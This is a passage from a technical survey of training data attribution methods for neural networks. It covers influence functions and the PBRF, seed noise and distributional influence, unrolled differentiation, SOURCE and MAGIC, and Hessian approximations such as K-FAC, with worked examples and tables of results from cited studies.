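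The researchers measured each of the five parts as the average distance between the outputs of successive versions of the model on the training data. All five were small for logistic regression. In networks for regression, image classification, image reconstruction and language modelling, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps together were larger than the linearisation and solver errors. Non-convergence contributed most in a two-layer transformer, a small language model trained for only ten epochs.

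Individually, the three gaps were sometimes small. In a version of the test that used the true Hessian, on data about the strength of concrete, the proximity gap was only 0.002, while the warm-start gap was 0.079 and the non-convergence gap was 0.082. The solver error averaged 0.017 and varied widely between deletions. Output distances also include any drift that extra training would have caused regardless of which example was removed. This drift can be large without changing which training example matters most to a query.

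The correlations are more informative for ranking examples. The table shows how well influence estimates of the change in MNIST test loss correlate with the actual change under three kinds of retraining, with rank correlations in brackets.

| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.22 (0.35) | −0.55 (0.01) |
| LeNet | 0.93 (0.52) | 0.32 (0.25) | −0.19 (0.12) |
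| AlexNet | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.51 (0.58) | −0.16 (−0.08) |
| VGG13 | 0.98 (0.77) | −0.28 (−0.51) | 0.45 (−0.07) |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.02 (0.09) | 0.09 (−0.06) |

Twenty deletions are too few to estimate a weak correlation precisely. The usual 95% interval around 0.22 runs from about −0.25 to 0.60, so the perceptron's scores might predict warm-start retraining moderately well or not at all. The interval around 0.98 is only 0.95 to 0.99. The perceptron's scores therefore clearly predict the PBRF better than they predict retraining, but how poorly they predict retraining is uncertain. The −0.55 is also suspicious because the rank correlation is 0.01, and a gap like that usually means that one or two extreme points produced the negative value.

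The effect of retraining is also harder to predict for examples chosen at random than for the highest-scoring ones, which Basu and colleagues used. They found a correlation of 0.83 for LeNet on MNIST, compared with 0.32 here for a warm start, although the two studies also differ in test images and weight decay. Chance variation between training runs is another possible cause of the mismatch, since most single examples barely affect a network and the variation may hide their effect.

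The two studies also disagree about depth. Basu and colleagues found that agreement with retraining got worse in deeper networks, while Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and the five parts of the discrepancy. Bae and colleagues also found that linearisation error was lower in wider networks and that stronger weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy.

### Is the PBRF the right target?

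Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as a gold standard for influence estimates. They argue that anyone trying to improve an algorithm has to know what quantity it is supposed to approximate. Researchers who distrusted the comparison with retraining had often instead counted how many deliberately mislabelled examples the scores recovered, but that count is a poor guide to whether, for example, a new solver is more accurate. Bae and colleagues seem right that a known target is needed, and that need would justify using the PBRF to compare solvers even if nobody cared about the PBRF for its own sake.

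They also argue that leave-one-out retraining cannot be the standard, because even a perfectly calculated influence function would disagree with it. Earlier tests had reduced the disagreement by using strong weight decay or training to convergence, which is not how people usually train networks. But someone who wants to know what retraining would do still needs that prediction even if influence functions can't provide it, so for them the three gaps are errors like any others.

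The non-convergence gap is the easiest to defend leaving out, since extra training has nothing to do with the removed example. Another way to handle it is to run a control that continues training on the full data for the same number of steps, and subtract its result from that of the run without the example. In the case where training stopped at 5, the run without the 10 ends at 2 and the control ends at 4, so the difference is the correct −2. The PBRF without damping gives −1.67 because it uses the pull of the 10 on a fit of 5, rather than on the fit of 4 that the control reaches.

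The case also relies on the claim that influence functions approximate the PBRF well. The correlations support this for small networks, but some of the agreement follows from how the PBRF is defined. Its derivative is the damped score, so the two must agree for small enough changes in a training example's weight, and more damping brings them closer still. High agreement shows that the calculation is accurate, but whether the result is useful depends on what the user wanted to know.

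One objection is that each λ defines a different PBRF, and the choice of λ can reverse a ranking. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (1, 0) and B has gradient (0, 0.1). With λ = 0.001, their scores have magnitudes of about 1.0 and 9.1, so B ranks first. With λ = 1, the magnitudes are about 0.5 and 0.1, so A ranks first. Each ranking is correct for the PBRF objective with that λ. A researcher can tune λ to match retraining better, but this again judges the scores against retraining.

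The PBRF also stays near the present model, so it can miss some effects people care about that involve larger changes. In the model with parameters a and b, the second training example was the only reason that a ended at 0. Retraining from scratch without it gives a = 1, but the PBRF gives no change because the trained model fits that example perfectly and the example's loss gradient is zero.

Few people seem likely to ask for the PBRF directly. A developer deciding whether to drop a data source usually wants to know how the next model would behave if trained without it. A writer whose books were in the training data may want to know what the model would be like if it had never been trained on them. Neither has a reason to hold the model's other predictions in place, as the PBRF does. The PBRF is closer to what a developer wants when making a small correction to a finished model.

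Bae and colleagues reply that the usual purposes of influence functions, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples, do not need exact retraining. This is a good answer for mislabelled data. The scores only have to put suspicious examples near the top of a list so that someone can check the labels, and whether a label is wrong does not depend on what retraining would show. The answer works less well for "influential" examples, because the word has no meaning until we say what change they are supposed to influence. The reply also supports using the scores more than it supports the PBRF as a standard, since any method that found the bad labels would serve the same purpose.

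### How long the prediction lasts

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) argue in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that an influence score can predict what happens over a limited number of further training steps, and that testing it against retraining from scratch is a mistake.

They first examine the formula's assumptions and find that convexity is not essential. If the Hessian at the present parameters is invertible, there is a nearby path of solutions along which the gradient of the reweighted loss keeps its present value, even if that value is not zero. The ordinary influence function is the derivative along this path. This defines influence for unconverged models without a Bregman divergence or damping, but the Hessian may still have large negative eigenvalues. In one of their image classifiers the smallest eigenvalue was about −5, so making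 every eigenvalue positive would take damping greater than 5, whereas the regularisation used in training was around 0.0001.

A more serious problem is that a training run on a slightly reweighted loss can drift away from the run on the original loss. Each step of gradient descent multiplies an existing difference between their parameters in a direction of curvature h by roughly 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. With h = 5 and η = 0.01, the factor is 0.95, and the difference shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after 100 steps. With h = −5, the factor is 1.05, and the difference grows about 130-fold over the same number of steps. Real curvature changes during training, but this is why small differences shrink in some models and grow in others.

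Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper bound on the drift. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps, the distance between the two runs is at most

C ε S (1 + exp(2AS)),

where C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. An upper bound does not show that the runs really separate this fast, so the researchers also measured the distance. They took a partly trained model, gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training, keeping the batch order and other random choices fixed. The distance grew exponentially in both BERT, a language model that they were training to classify film reviews, and a ResNet image classifier. Growth was fastest at the start and then settled to a slower exponential rate.

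They then tested whether the scores still predicted changes in loss as training went on. For 32 training examples and 16 test examples, they reduced the weight of each training example by 1/100, continued training, and compared the changes in test loss with scores computed at the starting point. They repeated the experiment nine times with different examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell and hovered around zero. For the ResNet, it was lower from the start and declined steadily. The random choices were the same in every run, so seed noise does not explain these declines.

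The experiment does not settle how long a prediction stays accurate when an example is actually removed. A weight of 1/100 is 500 times the share of one image in CIFAR-10's 50,000, and a smaller change should stay longer in the range where a linear prediction works. The scores were also computed only once, at the start, so they did not account for how later steps would carry the change forward. That omission, rather than a failure of first-order prediction itself, could explain some of the fading. But Barez and colleagues still list errors that build up during training among the main difficulties for data attribution.

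For quadratic losses, limiting the number of steps and penalising distance from the present model have similar effects, as Bae and colleagues point out. In the four-number example, seven steps of gradient descent from 4, on the undamped objective without the 10 and with a learning rate of 0.1, change the fit by −0.84. The PBRF with λ = 1 changes it by −0.86, so in this case damping of 1 has roughly the same effect as seven steps of further training.

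Schioppa and colleagues also tested a use within this range. For each wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the correct answer for the test example, and trained for at most 50 more steps. The comparison method relabelled random examples whose label matched the wrong prediction. For film reviews, relabelling the influential examples corrected far more predictions than relabelling random ones. For images, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average and took 6% fewer steps. Scores that become less predictive with longer training can still help correct individual predictions quickly, although the benefit was slight for the image model, whose scores predicted changes less well.

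### Measuring influence from a baseline dataset

Some researchers object to any measure of influence based on small perturbations of the present dataset. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) give the example of a smooth curve fitted to points, one of which lies exactly on the curve. Removing that point and refitting leaves the curve unchanged, so leave-one-out retraining gives the point no influence on nearby predictions. They find this counterintuitive because the point and its neighbours together hold the curve in place.

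Their alternative compares the present model with one trained on a baseline dataset, which has the same inputs but less informative labels. The labels change gradually from their baseline values at t = 0 to their real values at t = 1. At each stage the method uses the parameters θₜ that fit the current labels, and it credits every example with the effect of its own changing label. With m as the measurement and Hₜ as the Hessian at stage t, example i gets

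Iᵢ = −(1/n) ∫₀¹ ∇m(θₜ)ᵀ Hₜ⁻¹ gᵢ(t) dt,

where gᵢ(t) is the rate at which the gradient of example i's loss changes because its label is changing. The scores add up to the whole difference in the measurement between the baseline model and the present one. In practice the method replaces the integral with a sum over a few intermediate datasets, each of which needs its own trained model.

Yang and colleagues show that the ordinary influence function is a special case with a single step. For squared error, its implied baseline replaces each label with the model's prediction. An example that the model already fits has the same label in both datasets, so it scores zero.

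Suppose a model fits the mean of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4, and the measurement is the fitted value. Removing the 4 leaves the mean unchanged, and its influence score is zero. If the baseline labels are all 0, integrated influence gives the five numbers scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 2, which add up to 4, so the 4 gets a fifth of the total. If the baseline labels are all 3, the scores are −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 1.4, and the 3 gets a score of zero instead.

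These results don't contradict each other. Zero is the right answer for someone thinking of deleting the 4, while 0.8 is right for someone dividing up the distance between a fit of 0 and a fit of 4. The baseline has to be chosen, much as λ does in the PBRF. Yang and colleagues construct theirs by unlearning, aiming to erase both what is unique to each example and what it shares with others. A user needs a reason to care about the comparison with the baseline dataset, since deleting an example does not replace its label with a neutral one.

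## Random seeds, data order and training stages

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both choices. We can therefore ask how removing an example z would change one run, the average over many runs, or the whole distribution of models that training can produce.

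Let m(D, s) denote the measurement on the model trained on dataset D with seed s. The effect of removing training example z in one run is m(D without z, s) − m(D, s), where s is the seed that produced the model being studied. The average effect is the mean of this difference over all seeds. The effect on the distribution is the difference between the distribution of outputs from training on D and the distribution from training on D without z.

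Different measures of a training example's influence can disagree completely. Suppose half the seeds give an output of 0 and the other half give 10. Removing example A adds 1 to every run, removing B makes every run give 5, and removing C swaps the outputs of the two groups. Only removing A changes the mean output, only removing B changes the spread across seeds, and removing C changes individual runs the most.

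| Removed example | Change in a single run | Change in the mean | Change in the variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | +5 or −5 | 0 | −25 | 5 |
| C | +10 or −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C has the largest effect on any single run, but removing it does not change the distribution. C therefore matters to someone asking why a deployed model gave a certain answer, but a developer about to train a new model with a fresh seed can ignore it.

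### Influence on a distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues, defines the distributional influence of z as

Δ(distribution of m with z, distribution of m without z),

where Δ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. If X is the output of a random run with z and Y the output of a random run without it, three possible choices are

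- mean influence, E(X) − E(Y);
- variance increase influence, Var(Y) − Var(X);
- Wasserstein influence, W₂(X, Y).

The Wasserstein distance W₂ is the square root of the smallest average squared difference that can be obtained by pairing the runs in one distribution with those in the other. When the output is a single number, the best pairing matches the lowest output with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.

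In a synthetic regression problem with one input, the training point x₃₀ had the largest mean influence on a chosen prediction, but x₃₁ had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing x₃₁ changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. In a handwritten-digit classifier, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find examples whose removal would make an output vary less between runs while hardly changing its mean, and retraining confirmed this effect. A developer could use this method to make training more repeatable.

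To compare the rankings more systematically, they drew 20 random subsets for each of two networks, each leaving out 10% of the data, and trained 50 models on each subset. Averaged over the queries, the top two subsets by mean influence overlapped with the top two by Wasserstein influence by 47% for one network and 54% for the other. Their overlap with the top two by variance influence was only 8% and 11%, about what two random rankings would give. Some of this disagreement may be estimation error, because a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20% if the outputs are roughly normally distributed.

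Changes in variance are also harder to predict than changes in the mean. If δ is the predicted shift in the output m of each run, the predicted variance is

Var(m) + 2 Cov(m, δ) + Var(δ).

A shift that is the same in every run doesn't change the variance across runs, so a method has to predict how the example's effect differs between runs. Of the methods the paper tested, only unrolled differentiation, which follows each run step by step, had any success in predicting the changes in variance.

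### Why single deletions disappear in the noise

Removing one example from a large dataset usually changes the output much less than changing the seed does. Suppose the average effect of removal is d and the standard deviation between seeds is s. With R runs on each side, each average has a standard error of s/√R, and their difference has a standard error of s√(2/R). For d to be two standard errors, we need

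R = 8(s/d)².

If s is 50 times d, the comparison takes 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. That many runs give only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect, since the estimate will fall below two standard errors half the time. An 80% chance takes about twice as many runs.

Using the same seeds on both sides can reduce the number of pairs needed. If the outputs of paired runs have a correlation of c, the required number is 8(1 − c)(s/d)², so a correlation of 0.99 reduces it from 20,000 to 200. But Schioppa and colleagues measured that small differences between runs can grow quickly. When they do, the pairs become less alike as training continues.

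The noise is clear in tests of attribution methods. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between summed attribution scores and the outputs of retrained models. For neural networks, every method's LDS fell sharply when the retraining left out just one example. When they repeated the test with linear and logistic regression, solving for the exact minimum to remove seed noise, influence functions had a high LDS even for single deletions.

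Mlodozeniec and colleagues looked for the effect of leaving out single training examples in a small network trained on UCI Concrete, a dataset on the strength of concrete. The correlation between predictions and the outputs of individual retrained models was close to zero, but it rose towards 90% as they averaged the outputs over more seeds, up to hundreds. The original and retrained models had independent seeds, so the result did not depend on pairing similar runs. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but not invalid.

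That is convincing for this small network. By the formula above, 300 runs on each side are enough to detect an effect of about a sixth of the seed standard deviation, and measuring a correlation across many deletions requires less precision than judging each deletion separately. For a large language model, even 300 runs are too expensive, let alone 20,000. With so few runs, a poor leave-one-out correlation could come from noise or from a bad estimate, and the test can't separate the two. An average effect that small also hardly matters to someone who will train only one model, unless they plan to remove many examples whose effects add up.

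### Differentiating through training

Influence functions differentiate the minimum of a loss. Unrolled differentiation instead differentiates the training run itself, whether or not it reaches a minimum. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the parameters using a batch of B examples at a time:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (ηₜ/B) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θₜ),

where the sum covers the batch at step t and ηₜ is the learning rate. Multiply z's gradient by a weight w wherever z appears. At w = 1 this is ordinary training, and at w = 0 the example has no effect. Let rₜ be the derivative of θₜ with respect to w at w = 1. Differentiating the update gives

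rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) rₜ − (ηₜ/B) kₜ ∇L(z, θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss and kₜ is the number of times z appears in the batch. The recursion starts at r₀ = 0, because the initial parameters do not depend on w. Its first term carries earlier influence forward and its last term adds the new push from z. Removing z lowers w by 1, so the predicted change in the final parameters is −r at the last step.

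For example, suppose we fit the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 by gradient descent. We start from 0, use a learning rate of 0.1 and include all four numbers in every batch. We then repeat the run with the number 10 given zero weight.

| Steps | Fit to all four | Actual change | Unrolled estimate | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | −0.99 | −0.94 | −2.09 |
| 20 | 3.51 | −1.93 | −1.59 | −1.62 |
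| 50 | 3.98 | −2.02 | −1.52 | −1.51 |

After five steps, the influence function predicts more than twice the actual change because it describes the fit at convergence, while the unrolled estimate is nearly right. By 50 steps, the two estimates are almost the same, and both underestimate the actual change by about a quarter because they are first-order approximations.

This forward version needs little memory for the run itself, since it keeps only the current θₜ and rₜ. Computing the product Hₜrₜ takes roughly as much computation as another forward and backward pass through the network, and doesn't require storing Hₜ. But every training example, or group of examples, needs its own rₜ. For 10,000 examples and a million parameters, these vectors take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per number. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

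### When unrolling converges to the influence function

The agreement after 50 steps is a case of a more general theorem. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves that, under certain conditions, (θₜ, n rₜ) approaches with probability one the set of pairs

(θ*, −H⁺∇L(z, θ*) + v), with Hv = 0.

Here θ* is a local minimum and H is the Hessian there. The factor n only converts units, because w is measured in copies of one example and the influence function's ε is measured in whole datasets. H⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and keeps the zero eigenvalues at zero. The limit is therefore the influence function plus some vector v in H's null space, the directions in which the loss has no curvature.

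In a direction with positive curvature, each step shrinks the existing influence, so the effects of earlier steps gradually fade and the recursion settles where new contributions from z balance the shrinkage. In a direction with zero curvature, nothing shrinks, and the effects of all earlier steps accumulate in v. The theorem does not determine v or guarantee that it converges. For generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, v is zero throughout training.

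The conditions are much weaker than convexity but still demanding. The gradients and curvature must be bounded and change smoothly. The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with a rate of 1/t. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that θₜ and rₜ stay bounded. The run must end at a local minimum, because near a saddle point an arbitrarily small change can send training in a different direction, and rₜ then diverges.

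Three more conditions concern the region around the minima. The gradient of z's loss must have no component in the flat directions, because repeated appearances of z would otherwise push the parameters along those directions with nothing to push them back. The non-zero curvatures must stay above a fixed positive value, or the pseudoinverse could become arbitrarily large. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps must approach the minima fast enough.

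Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on UCI Concrete by comparing the changes that unrolling and influence functions predicted. The correlation between them reached about 90% late in training and was higher for smaller learning rates. The gradient of the measurement had only a tiny component in the null space, so v barely affected the predictions. The test did not compare either estimate with retraining. In a separate demonstration on the same dataset, they removed a subset of the data and used unrolling to predict the new distribution of outputs. The predicted distribution was closer than the original distribution to the one obtained by retraining, in both mean and Wasserstein distance.

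The same paper derives influence functions from distributions in a second way. It treats the trained parameters as a random draw with probability proportional to exp(−βR(θ)), where a larger β concentrates the draws around the global minima. As β grows, the influence function becomes the best way to shift each draw to match the distribution for the reweighted loss, among all sufficiently small shifts. SGD only resembles the process that would produce such draws. The result also assumes that z's loss is the same at every global minimum, so it excludes cases where z affects which minimum a run finds. In the opening table, removing example C turned a run that gives 0 into one that gives 10, which a small shift cannot do.

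The convergence theorem often doesn't apply to ordinary training. If a run stops early, rₜ may be far from its limit, as it was after five steps in the table. A constant learning rate violates the requirement that the squared learning rates have a finite sum, and the parameters can keep moving around a minimum without settling. A schedule that reaches zero after a fixed number of steps violates the requirement that the learning rates have an infinite sum.

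Training in several stages is a particularly awkward case. Suppose a model learns from dataset 1 and then trains to convergence on dataset 2. During the second stage, examples from dataset 1 no longer contribute to the parameter updates, so their influence shrinks in every direction in which the dataset 2 loss curves. If the second stage runs long enough, any remaining influence is in the flat directions, and the theorem leaves that component, v, undetermined.

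### Splitting a run into segments

SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, approximates unrolling by dividing training into a few segments. Within each segment, it holds the learning rate, the Hessian and the gradient of z's loss fixed at their averages, η̄, H̄ and ḡ. It also ignores correlations between steps and between segments.

Over a segment of K steps, influence from earlier training shrinks by the factor

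S = (I − η̄H̄)ᴷ ≈ exp(−η̄K H̄).

An example's effect on the final model depends on when the model saw it. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps left, an early change to the parameters in a direction of curvature 1 shrinks to less than 0.01% of its size, while one in a direction of curvature 0.01 keeps about 90%. An example that the model saw only at the start can therefore still matter, but mainly in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

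The segment also adds pushes of its own. Adding them up gives a geometric series, so the contribution to the predicted change on removal is

p = (1/n)(I − exp(−η̄K H̄)) H̄⁻¹ ḡ.

SOURCE multiplies each segment's p by the S of every later segment and adds the results. Treating the first five steps of the four-number example as a single segment gives −0.91, compared with −0.94 for exact unrolling.

In a direction of curvature σ, the formula for p multiplies the gradient by (1 − exp(−η̄Kσ))/σ. This is close to 1/σ where the curvature is high and close to η̄K where it is low. The damped influence function's multiplier, 1/(σ + λ), behaves similarly if λ = 1/(η̄K). This equation expresses the earlier match between damping and a limited number of steps. For 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, λ is 0.1, and at σ = 0.1 the two multipliers are 6.3 and 5.

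Bae and colleagues usually saved six checkpoints (copies of the model during training) in their experiments, so SOURCE took about six times as much compute as influence functions with the same curvature approximation. A faster version instead averages the parameters within each segment of training, and with three segments it takes about three times as much compute as influence functions. Both versions need the saved checkpoints and the training settings, which an outsider studying a finished model may not have.

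The experiment tested several methods on a three-layer network trained to classify small pictures of clothing. The table shows the LDS, measured by retraining on random halves of the data, for scores from one training run and for scores averaged over ten.

| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Faster SOURCE | 0.42 | 0.48 |
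| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

TracIn adds up dot products of gradients at the checkpoints without using curvature. Hydra follows the whole run but treats every Hessian as zero. Its low score suggests that tracking each step helps little if the method ignores how later steps shrink earlier influence. Averaging the influence function over ten training runs improved it a great deal, almost to the level of SOURCE with one run.

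SOURCE's advantage was clearer where the usual theory fails. When networks trained for only three epochs on data with 30% of the labels or targets corrupted, SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn. The researchers also tested two-stage training. They trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees, and traced its final behaviour to the first stage. Influence functions cannot represent stages, so the researchers had to pool the two datasets as though training had used them together. SOURCE also did well on this test, and in these harder settings a single run of SOURCE usually beat the ten-run versions of the other methods.

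SOURCE can still be inaccurate when curvature changes quickly within a segment, which Bae and colleagues say is likely in the pretraining of large transformers. Using more segments would help but would require more computation. The largest model they tested had 120 million parameters, so their results do not show how many segments a much larger pretraining run would need.

### Exact derivatives of one run

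SOURCE estimates an average over the random choice of batches. *MAGIC*, by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, instead fixes the randomness and computes an exact derivative for one run. This suits questions about a particular model, provided its developers can replay the training.

Working backwards makes such a calculation practical for many training examples at once. The backward sweep starts with a = ∇m(θ) at the end of training and goes through the training steps in reverse. At step t, each example z in the batch has −(ηₜ/B) aᵀ∇L(z, θₜ) added to its score, and then a is replaced with (I − ηₜHₜ)a. One sweep scores every training example for one measurement, whereas the forward recursion needs a separate vector for each example. Each new measurement requires a new sweep.

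The sweep is difficult because it needs the parameters in reverse order. For a model with 120 million parameters and 10,000 training steps, storing every version at four bytes per parameter takes about 4.8 terabytes, excluding the optimiser's variables. Saving only every hundredth version and recomputing the others one block at a time reduces this to about 96 gigabytes but requires running training a second time. The second run must reproduce the original batches and other random choices.

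Fixing the randomness also removes seed noise from the test. The target is no longer an average, so one retrained model per deletion is enough to check a prediction about one run. However, the result may not hold for another seed. In the opening table, removing C raises the output by 10 in a run that gave 0 and lowers it by 10 in a run that gave 10. Even for one seed, an exact derivative gives only a linear prediction, which may be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a whole example.

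### Errors in trajectory methods

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the size of such errors. They removed an example from a single update, replayed the rest of the run with the same batches, and compared the change in validation loss with the prediction. This test is narrower than removing the example from the dataset, because an example seen in ten epochs has ten such effects and full removal combines them.

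They sort the errors into three groups: mismatches between the formula and the actual training procedure, approximations within the method, and computing effects such as rounding. The most important mismatch is in the optimiser. Trajectory methods usually assume SGD, but most modern models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares and uses both to compute each parameter's update. Removing an example changes these averages, so it also alters how the model responds to later examples.

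Deng and colleagues derived a version of unrolling that follows AdamW, but the computing resources it needs still grow in proportion to the number of steps. The table shows rank correlations with the replayed runs at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

| Training task | Learning rate | Assuming SGD | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, multilayer perceptron | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
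| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Following the right optimiser improved the predictions in every case, and for GPT-2 they went from weak to fairly strong. Relative gains can be misleading, however, because the convolutional network's correlation rose by 500% at the higher learning rate but was still only 0.09.

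Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps after the removal. Near the end of training, the method ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates on the digit tasks. Lowering the learning rate improves the predictions, but the model learns less unless training also runs longer, and a developer would not normally accept a worse model to get better attribution.

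The researchers also found a way to estimate, without retraining, which scores are likely to be wrong. Their estimate uses quantities from the unrolling plus one more Hessian-vector product per step. On small digit classifiers, it had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error in the parameters. The largest model in their study had about a billion parameters. They did not examine *MAGIC*, so these figures are not direct evidence of its accuracy.

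The same trade-off appeared when they used the scores to choose training data during a run. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. For the perceptron, the best horizon they tried was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

### Influence that changes sign during training

An example's influence can also change because the model is learning something new. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, both starting at 0. It outputs u + 0.2v for example A, u − 0.2v for B, and u for both C and D. The targets are 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D, and training uses squared error, full batches and a learning rate of 0.1.

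Extra weight on A throughout training raises u, which lifts B's output towards its target, and also raises v, which pushes B's output down. The loss has 50 times less curvature along v, so the downward effect takes much longer to build up. The table gives the derivative of B's output with respect to the extra weight ε on A.

| Training steps | Influence of A on B's output |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.49 |
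| 100 | +0.30 |
| 336 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.37 |
| 3,000 | −0.50 |

Early in training, the model responds to what A and B have in common, so training on A raises B's output. Once the model has had time to use the feature that separates them, training on A lowers B's output. B's output stays below its target throughout, so A begins as a helpful example and ends as a harmful one.

Neural networks can show the same reversal when they learn broad categories before narrower ones. A picture of a robin might help a network recognise a penguin while it is still learning what birds look like, and then make this harder once it starts to tell species apart. Influence can also peak sharply as the network moves from one stage to the next. In language models, the influence of one token on another changes around known stages of training.

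This means an attribution question has to specify a checkpoint. At 3,000 steps, the score correctly indicates that removing A would help B. But if someone removes A because of that score and stops training after 100 steps, the prediction for B will be worse. A method that averages over a long segment of training can also hide the reversal, because the early and late effects partly cancel.

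## How curvature is approximated and what the errors cost

A network with a million parameters has a curvature matrix with a trillion entries, which needs four terabytes of storage at four bytes per entry. Influence functions need the product of this matrix's inverse with a gradient, and SOURCE needs similar products for each segment of training. For large networks, practical methods approximate the matrix, shorten the gradients, or compute the product in small steps. One newer family of methods avoids the inverse.

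An error in the curvature matrix changes the score more in a flat direction than an error of the same size does in a steep one, because the score uses the matrix's inverse. Suppose the curvature is 10 in a steep direction and 0.1 in a flat one. The inverse then multiplies the steep component of a gradient by 0.1 and the flat component by 10. An approximation that adds 0.1 to the steep curvature lowers its multiplier from 0.1 to about 0.099, while adding 0.1 to the flat curvature lowers its multiplier from 10 to 5. If a query and a training example both have the gradient (1, 1), the score should have magnitude 10.1. The steep error leaves it almost unchanged, but the flat error reduces it to 5.1.

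Damping reduces this sensitivity. With λ = 1, the same error lowers the flat multiplier only from 0.91 to 0.83.

### From the full Hessian to separate layers

The usual chain of approximations starts by replacing the Hessian H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. The two differ by

H − G = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ gᵢₖ ∇²fₖ(xᵢ),

where fₖ is the network's k-th output and gᵢₖ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to that output. Besides vanishing for a model that fits its data exactly, the difference is zero if the network is linear in its parameters, as very wide networks approximately are during training. In networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, the outputs are also piecewise linear in any one layer's weights. H and G then agree within each layer and differ only in the terms that link layers. G is as large as H, so this step saves no memory, only the work of computing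 the network's second derivatives.

The next step keeps a separate block Gₗ for each layer l and sets everything else to zero:

G⁻¹ ≈ diag(G₁⁻¹, …, G_L⁻¹).

A block-diagonal approximation keeps the curvature terms within each layer and discards those between layers. With ten layers of equal size, the blocks take a tenth of the memory of the full matrix and a hundredth of the work to invert, because the work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its size. The discarded terms measure how much changes in different layers affect the outputs in the same way, so the approximation is exact if these effects do not overlap on average.

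A network with two layers of one weight each shows what goes wrong when the block version of G ignores interactions between layers. Suppose the output is uvx, with u = v = 1, and the loss is squared error on a single input x = 1. Raising u a little and lowering v by the same amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, so G has zero curvature in that direction. The block version gives every direction a curvature of 1, including this one.

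### Kronecker factors and corrected eigenvalues

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so even its own block has a trillion entries. K-FAC uses the fact that the gradient for one example is an outer product saᵀ, where a holds the layer's inputs and s holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs, before the activation function. The block is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ. The Kronecker product ⊗ builds a large matrix by multiplying each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. K-FAC replaces the average of these products with the product of two averages:

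Gₗ = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ssᵀ] = A ⊗ S.

This approximates G under cross-entropy only if s is computed from labels sampled from the model's own predicted probabilities. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so applying it to a gradient written as a matrix V only requires computing S⁻¹VA⁻¹. The two factors have two million entries in total and take up eight megabytes, compared with four terabytes for the full matrix.

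K-FAC is exact when the inputs a and derivatives s are independent. It doesn't account for whether large inputs and large derivatives tend to occur on the same examples. Suppose a layer has a single weight and there are two examples. If (a, s) is (2, 0.5) for one and (0.5, 2) for the other, both gradients and the curvature equal 1. If the pairs are (2, 2) and (0.5, 0.5), the curvature is about 8. K-FAC gives about 4.5 in both cases, because the averages of a² and s² are the same.

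EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, U, but measures the mean squared gradient along each of them:

Gₗ ≈ U diag(σ₁, σ₂, …) Uᵀ, with σₖ = E[(Uᵀg)ₖ²],

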